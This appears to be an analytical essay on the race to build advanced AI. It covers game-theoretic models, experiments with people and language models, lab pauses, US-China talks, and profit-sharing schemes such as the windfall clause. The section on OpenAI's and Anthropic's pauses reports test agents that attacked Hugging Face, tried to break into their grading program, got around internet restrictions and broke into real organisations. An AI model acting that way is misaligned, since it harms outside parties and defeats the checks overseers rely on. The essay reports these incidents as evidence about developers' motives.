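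In Gan's model with three developers, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In his main case the ratio is exactly three, so rivals hardly react. A two-thirds levy on the prize would lower the ratio to one. The race would then be much slower overall, but if one developer slowed down a little more, its rivals would speed up slightly.

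In Gan's calculations, immediate open publication slows developers to the pace they would keep under a common rule, and it is the only alternative that also lowers the risk to 6 percent. It removes both the contest and the uncounted hazard, because each developer's research moves all of them forward.

### Whether rivals could slow down without a rule

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly fails because every developer gains by breaking it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, so a firm that breaks a pledge can expect its rival to start racing too. Under some conditions, this threat keeps both firms slow.

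Safety research in their model advances at a steady speed g, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a firm can develop AI. There is no danger while both firms stay within what safety research can handle. If either goes beyond it, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate a as its own AI improves and shrink at rate b as its rival's improves, with a larger than b. (The paper uses the Greek letters alpha and beta.)

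If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (a − b), but they are exposed to the hazard of disaster. When the hazard is below that gain, they race. When it is above the gain, both can keep to the safe pace without outside enforcement, but they may still race unless the hazard is also above (1 − g) × a. Between the two limits, each firm does what it expects the other to do.

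Sharing the gains would make restraint harder to sustain if its only effect were to lower b by making a rival's progress less harmful. When both firms advance, each loses some profit to the other, and this loss helps make a joint race unattractive. If a government compensated the firms for that loss, racing together would be more profitable.

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss sharing, but their formulas can separate this kind of compensation from an exchange of profits. The example below sets a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2, and assumes a constant hazard whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The last row is accurate while the firms are nearly level.

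| | a | b | Restraint can last if the hazard is at least | Racing can last if the hazard is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A government covers part of the harm from a rival's progress | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Each firm gives the other a fifth of its profits | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Exchanging profits lowers a and b by the same amount. A firm loses less from its rival's progress but also gains less from its own. The hazard needed for restraint stays the same, but the hazard that rules out racing falls. At a hazard of 0.9, firms that share nothing could race or hold back, but firms that exchange a fifth of their profits would hold back. At 0.6, government compensation would rule out restraint that was otherwise possible.

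The firms also have to notice cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product. At moderate hazards, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheat gain a larger lead. In the example, with a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 3, exchanging a fifth of profits would let restraint survive a delay about two and a half times as long as it could without sharing. Sharing and monitoring can therefore partly replace each other, which is an argument for sharing even when it would not stop a race by itself.

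In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) is more pessimistic about danger as a deterrent. In his model of two players deciding when to deploy AI, a catastrophe harms a player just as much if its rival causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting the rival do so. Players may deploy even when they expect a net loss, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of cases in which this happens.

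Fudenberg and Koh find instead that greater danger favours restraint. In their model, a firm that holds back can lead its rival to do the same, so its choice affects whether the disaster happens. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can see and respond to each other before it is too late. If they can, fear of a catastrophe encourages restraint, but if one hidden breakthrough could decide the outcome, Tan's assumption is closer to the truth.

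Tan finds that liability and sharing the prize can together remove the cases in which players deploy at an expected loss. Liability makes a careless deployment more expensive, and sharing makes it less important to deploy first. Gan's results also support combining them, because the hazard a developer doesn't count and the prize multiply each other. A developer that had to count all its own hazard would slow down after a much smaller cut in the prize. But no court can collect damages from a developer that the catastrophe has destroyed, so liability would have to work through insurance or penalties for taking the risk.

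### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a small race for money. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, recruited online, with data from 2024 and 2025. Each person played as a company and in every round chose between Safe, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

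A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The last column shows what each player would earn on average if both always played Unsafe. If both always played Safe, each would earn 59.

| Maximum chance of a setback | People | Unsafe choices after the opening round | Average earnings if both always play Unsafe |
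|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when a pair that always chose it would lose nearly all its money. The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent group later. A test of people's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either.

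The strongest predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were at an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if their opponent had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for their opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind tended to choose it less often. The researchers looked for all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

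The opponent's last move mattered, which suggests that people might hold back if they could see their rivals doing the same, as Fudenberg and Koh predict. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in all four models one developer's catastrophe harms the others too.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models playing the same game with 340 people from the earlier experiment. That experiment's two authors also worked on this paper. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. The rate was 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, 56 percent for people, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

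People and models had similar averages but played differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns and found people in all of them, while most models kept to a few. Telling a model to act as a risk-taking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues checked this most thoroughly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the game only 22 percent of the time, and expected earnings only 17 percent of the time. The newer models may do better, but their choices alone can't show whether they understood the race or just preferred the word "safe".

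Small trials with three, four and five players did not show the steady rise in risk that Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. These results are weak evidence against the prediction, because adding players also changed the payments in each round and made the instructions longer.

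Both experiments used a prize of 100 units in every game, so neither tested whether sharing it would make players more careful. The same game could test this cheaply. Take a race of nine rounds with a maximum setback risk of 90 percent, against an opponent who always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59. Playing Unsafe once wins the race unless there is a setback, which has a 10 percent chance, and earns 99 on average. If the loser received 40 of the 100 units, playing Unsafe once would earn 63 on average, and if the loser received 45, it would earn slightly less than always playing Safe. Researchers could compare these versions to see whether people become more careful as the reward for winning shrinks, or keep racing because they want to win.

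## Whether developers and states race for money, power or security

Developers and states may race to build advanced AI for money, for influence over how people use it, or for safety from a hostile rival. Sharing profits would compensate the losers only for the money, so its effect on the race depends on which of these the racers want most.

| What the racer mainly wants | If the loser gets a share of the profits | If a limit binds every rival and outsiders can check it |
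|---|---|---|
| Profit | Slows down | Accepts, because nobody gets ahead |
| Influence over how AI turns out | Hardly changes | Accepts if it already has enough influence |
| To keep a worse rival from winning | Hardly changes | Accepts if it trusts the checks on that rival |
| Safety from attack (states) | Hardly changes | Accepts |
| Dominance (states) | Hardly changes | Refuses, unless the limit locks in its lead |

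It is hard to infer motives from conduct because money also buys power and security. A developer that wants influence needs billions of dollars for computing power, so if it slowed down after a new tax, the reason might just be that it could afford fewer chips. What executives and presidents give up is better evidence of their motives than what they say. Their statements are weak evidence because a dangerous rival sounds like a better reason to hurry than a large shareholding.

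### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to break into the program grading them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

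In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training more widely, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

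OpenAI's rivals kept going, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A developer that cared only about being first would have been unlikely to give them that chance.

A developer that cared only about profit might still have paused for two weeks. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If investors want a 10 percent annual return, delaying all future profits by two weeks would cost about $5 billion, or 0.4 percent of that valuation. The pause would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a company-ruining scandal by 0.4 percentage points. A pause long enough to lose customers to Anthropic would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI puts safety before money.

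Anthropic's pauses also did it little visible harm. Its own models had broken into real organisations during tests, and on 31 August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. It had presumably finished training that model earlier, so the pause may have been real, but it didn't delay the release.

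Some employees have given up more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he probably gave up a lot of money. But when worried employees leave, they no longer influence how fast the company develops AI, and the remaining staff are less worried on average.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

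Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written more about his motives than most executives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He also fears that if careful companies stopped developing AI, authoritarian powers would have it to themselves. And he feels personal urgency because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

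Some people want advanced AI because it could bring cures sooner. This motive is separate from money, power or security, and neither a dividend nor a treaty would weaken it. Someone who holds it would slow down only if haste put the cures at risk. Amodei now argues something close to this, that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each developer, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The New Indian Express reported that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within two days.

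Their support is weak evidence of motive, because in Gan's model even developers that care only about profit gain from a common rule. A speed limit could also protect whoever is ahead. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and The New Indian Express responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually end up acquiring their own regulation. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology writer Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch OpenAI and Anthropic. He also mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's stock listing, which could value the company at more than $2 trillion.

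The plan has support from outside the leading companies, which suggests it isn't only a way to protect them. Elon Musk, whose company trails the leaders, supported it, although Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which also trails, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Views within Meta also differ. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against handing society over to AI and asked researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

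In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) also worries about China, but he would pause American research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume research only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

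So fear of a worse rival doesn't by itself explain why someone keeps racing. Amodei and Lifland differ mainly about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland expects it to take many years, much longer than the American lead.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices but says that at other times it doesn't. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei reports that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices after recruits turn them down and cite those practices as the reason. If developers can gain influence this way, one that wanted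 only influence would have less reason to be first.

Money could still corrupt a sincere developer. In a January essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Quartz interpreted the essay partly as positioning by the head of a leading developer. That may be right, but Amodei was also describing a pressure on his own company.

#### China as an argument for other things

Many people who warn about China would profit from looser rules at home. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. It has raised more than $125 million in a year, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*.

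Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead could be true even if it is self-serving, but Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He still agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

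### What Washington and Beijing have done

Trump usually justifies his refusal to slow AI by citing the need to stay ahead of China. According to Ferguson, he postponed an order on government reviews of new models in May because it might hinder the American lead, then signed a weaker, voluntary version in June. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi then urged AI safeguards at the summit (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

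Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI) on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it. The companies may have signed because they care about safety, or because a voluntary accord makes a binding law less likely. The accord let the government respond to public worry without slowing anyone down.

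Talks with China moved further than Trump's statements suggested. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials had already held their first AI dialogue. At the September summit, the two presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The countries would use it to warn each other of serious incidents. They also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

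Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a broader account, saying Xi had asked both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

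None of these agreements shares money. Trump changed his position in two months without China offering him a dividend, which fits the prediction for states that fear attack or accidents. He also had domestic reasons. Technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and in the midterm elections voters from both parties had opposed unlimited data centre growth.

The same theory predicts that frightened states will want limits they can verify, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Both governments gave up little by making their military understanding, and it does little to bind them. VOA reports that no written statement included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

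Limits on AI may still be too hard to verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them. According to The New Indian Express, a limit on how fast AI improves itself would have the same problem, because a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

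#### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A government that wanted only money would let Nvidia sell to everyone, so the rule suggests that security or dominance matters more. The rule may also have a commercial motive, because it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, which may win customers from foreign data centres. Trump has also suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

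Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, even with licences available, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. A buyer interested only in cheap computing power would probably order more, so China may be accepting worse chips for a while to avoid depending on a rival. But Bessent has an interest in reporting low demand, since it makes American controls look less costly.

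Export controls and Chinese self-reliance are an example of a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to be safe make the other feel less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI makes this worse because nobody can count it like missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was falling behind. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race might prompt it to start.

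#### China's offers to share

China has shared AI by courting other countries with open-source models, as Roytburg reports. This gives up possible revenue, so profit is unlikely to be the government's main motive. The government could be acting out of generosity, or seeking influence in countries that would otherwise depend on American companies. Releasing the models might also be ordinary business strategy by developers that are behind, since a free model lowers the price their competitors can charge.

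Beijing's appeals for safeguards can also be read in two ways, because limits on the most advanced AI would constrain the leader more than the follower. Alberto reports that Xi dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei did call for tighter chip controls in the essay, so the accusation was at least partly fair.

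### Whether the contest is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The two developers in the earlier payoff table face this dilemma. RAND, an American research institute, developed the idea in the 1950s, and its *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses it to introduce the contest over AI.

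*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China. In the model, economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but each has reason to sabotage the other, so both do. The contest becomes more unstable when the model includes powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or the option of striking first. The last version adds shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, which could make cooperation possible.

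Those who reject the comparison, including the researcher Katja Grace in 2023, begin with that shared danger. Suppose a state gains 10 if it wins the race and loses 10 if the other state wins, and both states lose 90 if there is a disaster. If neither builds advanced AI, both get 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning, and whether there is a disaster depends on the winner's system. The table shows what one state can expect.

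| | Chance of disaster 5% | Chance of disaster 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state builds | +5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a state still prefers to build if its rival builds, but it prefers to hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each settles for a rabbit if he expects the other to leave. Neither side would want to break an agreement as long as it trusted the other to keep it.

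The change happens when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a disaster. Here that threshold is 10/100, or 10 percent. If the loss from a disaster were only as large as the gain from winning, the threshold would be 50 percent.

The harm from losing doesn't appear in that formula, but it affects how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If the winner gave half its gain to the loser, 22 percent would be enough. If the loser lost security that money couldn't restore, the payment would lower the threshold only to 30 percent, and only because winning would be worth less.

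As in the Armstrong model, both sides also have to believe in the danger. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax", so he may think the left-hand column applies even if Xi thinks the right-hand one does. A state that believes it is in the left-hand column builds regardless of what its rival does, and the rival then builds too. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with a similar result. It predicts that if the leading state pauses and the follower races to catch up, greater fear of a catastrophe will stop the follower, but cutting its supply of chips won't. Persuading officials that the danger is real might therefore slow the race more than any payment would.

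### Evidence that would separate the motives

Anthropic's stock listing may offer some evidence about motives. If the company sells new shares, the money can buy computing power, which is useful whether the goal is money, power or security. If founders and early investors sell a large part of their own shares, personal wealth probably matters more to them. Founders who sell shares but keep special voting rights would be putting control ahead of money, especially if buyers paid less as a result.

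Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gains less than either company's executives do when one beats the other. If investors like Amazon decided how fast the companies raced, the race should be milder than if the companies had separate owners. It doesn't look mild, which suggests that executives have more say than those investors or want something other than the shares' combined value.

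The best test of executives' motives would be whether they would give up first place by pausing while their own models were behaving well. The 2026 pauses all followed accidents, so the companies might have stopped only to protect their reputations. It would also help to know whether OpenAI resumed training because it had solved the problem or because Anthropic was pulling ahead.

Once the promised guardrails are drafted, states' responses to them should help show whether they are racing for money, power or security. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to agree a pact on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, and he will need American and Chinese consent. If Washington accepted inspections but refused any limit that let China catch up, it would be protecting its lead as well as its safety. China's motive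 was probably never money if it turned down generous access to American AI and kept building its own chips.

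## Whether a promise to share can be made binding

Even a racer that wants only money will keep racing if it doubts that the winner will pay what it promised. In the example of the two developers, an even chance of not being paid was enough to restart the race. Rivals make the promise while they still need something from each other, but it comes due later, when the winner may be too rich or powerful for anyone to force it to pay.

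Some promises hold because a court will enforce them, and others because the promiser would lose more by breaking them than by keeping them. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière, which had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the government of the Belgian Congo money for social welfare. It feared criticism and nationalisation, according to *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. A promise made out of fear lasts only as long as the fear does. The parties can also avoid relying on a promise by handing over money, shares or control before anyone has won the race.

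### The windfall clause as a contract

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause as a contract between a developer and a separate body, the distributor, which would spend the developer's payments for the public's benefit. The amount the developer owes each year depends on its profits as a share of world output. The dollar figures below assume world output of $110 trillion.

| Part of the year's profit | In dollars | Share of that part owed |
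|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Up to $110 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

When the proposal came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the world that earned enough to owe anything. A developer with profits of $2.2 trillion would owe about $230 billion, or 10 percent. At $11 trillion it would owe 18 percent. (Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* gives this last figure as under 2 percent of profits, but that is the payment as a share of world output.)

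The schedule, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an illustration, would raise enormous sums but probably wouldn't slow a race much. In Gan's model, the winner has to give the public about a third of the prize to lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent.

Directors of American companies can give company money away only if they reasonably believe this serves the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing. They imagine a developer with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. Its expected payments, discounted to the present, come to about $650 million, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Shareholders would have about three years from signing to challenge the clause. If a developer waited to sign until a windfall was likely, the expected cost would be much higher and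 its directors would find the clause harder to justify.

#### What a court could do about a breach

The distributor could sue if the developer didn't pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's post about English law, argues that the distributor probably wouldn't recover enough. English courts can award damages for a lost chance of receiving money, but they ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". A developer that broke the contract just before its breakthrough could argue that nobody can seriously expect one company to earn more than 1 percent of world output. Signing the clause has a low expected cost because a windfall looks unlikely, but that also weakens the distributor's claim for damages.

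Breaking the contract could then be more profitable than keeping it. Suppose keeping it would cost a developer $100 billion, while breaking it would cost $1 billion in legal fees and carry a 40 percent chance of having to pay the $100 billion anyway. The expected cost of breaking it is $41 billion. Unless the developer would also lose customers or staff, breaking the contract would save it money until the distributor's chance of winning in full reached 99 percent.

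The post suggests letting a panel of experts decide how likely the windfall was, though a developer would try to appoint sceptics. It also suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash. English courts usually consider damages enough when someone fails to pay money, but they may order a company to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. The distributor should owe the developer something in return, such as publicity for the developer's giving, because an English court won't order anyone to carry out a one-sided promise.

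#### Moving the profits out of reach

A developer might try to avoid paying by assigning its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of everything it owns. The developer might also pay the money to shareholders as dividends first, but American companies can pay dividends only from what is left after their debts, and those debts would include what it owed under a binding windfall clause.

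Selling the technology is a more serious loophole. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would gain nothing unless a buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller. That doesn't hold under their own payment schedule, which takes a larger share of larger profits. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in a single year, and otherwise earns nothing. If the developer keeps it, the expected payment under the clause is about $79 billion. If the developer sells it early for its expected value of $500 billion, the developer owes only $3.9 billion, and the buyer owes nothing if it never signed the clause.

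The contract could forbid sales to companies that haven't signed. But according to the post on remedies, an English court won't make a developer break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. Publicizing the clause widely might help, since a buyer that knew about it would find it harder to claim good faith.

#### When the developer is stronger than the court

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a developer with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest that the developer pay the distributor's lawyers and give the distributor access to any AI that would help in a lawsuit. The developer would presumably resist both once it had decided not to share its profits.

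The Collective Intelligence Project objects that the clause takes effect only after power has become concentrated, and would rather spread computing power, skills and ownership early. It also doubts that governments would let a company grow that large. The Bell System, which dominated American telephone service, had revenue below 2 percent of US output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government later broke it up.

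A government that can still control the developer can also tax it, so people in that country may not need the clause. Foreigners would need it more, because they can't vote for the tax. O'Keefe and colleagues count worldwide distribution as one of the clause's main advantages over taxation. But foreigners would depend on the courts of a country whose own citizens might prefer to keep the money.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

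OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above the cap. If a $10 million investment returned $3 billion, for example, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

OpenAI's profit cap is the closest real case to a windfall clause, and it ended before producing any money. Investors were the main reason. SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a windfall clause could send investors to competitors that hadn't signed one. They suggested paying the public in shares and giving new investors first claim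 on the profits.

The beneficiaries couldn't themselves enforce the original terms. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained changes, then agreed in October 2025 not to object.

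#### What the foundation received

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the cap. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation got shares worth about $130 billion in exchange. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the plan, puts this stake at 26 percent of the company, compared with about 2 percent under the old structure. The foundation will also receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

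Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. In the invented example below, investors and employees can receive up to about $1 trillion under the cap. The nonprofit gets 2 percent of the first trillion and everything after that.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part under the old cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
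| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.02 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the foundation is better off under the new arrangement unless profits exceed about $1.3 trillion. The extra shares would narrow the gap in the bottom rows, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The new arrangement gives the public more if profits are ordinary, but much less if they reach the extreme levels the cap was meant for.

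The 26 percent stake also does less to slow the race than a cap, which takes money only from very large gains. A cap resembles the levy on the prize alone that reduced the risk in Gan's model, whereas the stake takes the same share of every outcome, like the equal levy that changed nothing. *Not For Private Gain* adds that the tenfold target could lead the foundation itself to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

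The foundation already holds its shares, so it doesn't have to wait for a winner to keep a promise. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September 2026, a 26 percent stake would be worth $364 billion, though shares sold to newer investors have probably reduced the percentage. But in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi argues that the nonprofit has already lost one valuable claim, and he doubts that OpenAI will honour the new one.

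OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Microsoft came out of the negotiations with a stake worth about $135 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). It also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). In the same deal, Microsoft gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and won the $250 billion Azure contract.

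#### Who controls the company

OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

But the foundation's control depends on a special class of shares that its board can give up. It would have to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. According to Not For Private Gain, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors at the time of the restructuring. The duty that the foundation's directors owe to humanity therefore depends on their willingness to enforce it against a company they also run, or on an attorney general's willingness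 to sue them.

### The pledge to stop competing and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a promise that would directly reduce the number of racers. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter suggests this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

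In the Armstrong model, a pledge by the leader's closest rival to stop could improve safety more than any payment, because the leader could then take more care with less risk of being overtaken. The pledge should also be easier to enforce than a promise to share profits, because the developer that has to keep it is behind in the race.

However, nobody outside OpenAI has a clear right to enforce the pledge. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI. The California agreement requires the company to publish the Charter, which Not For Private Gain counts as an important concession. But the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. Anthropic and Google have each arguably had the best model at some point, and OpenAI kept competing with both. This didn't necessarily break the pledge, since OpenAI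 could say that neither was close enough to AGI.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026 because of competition, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

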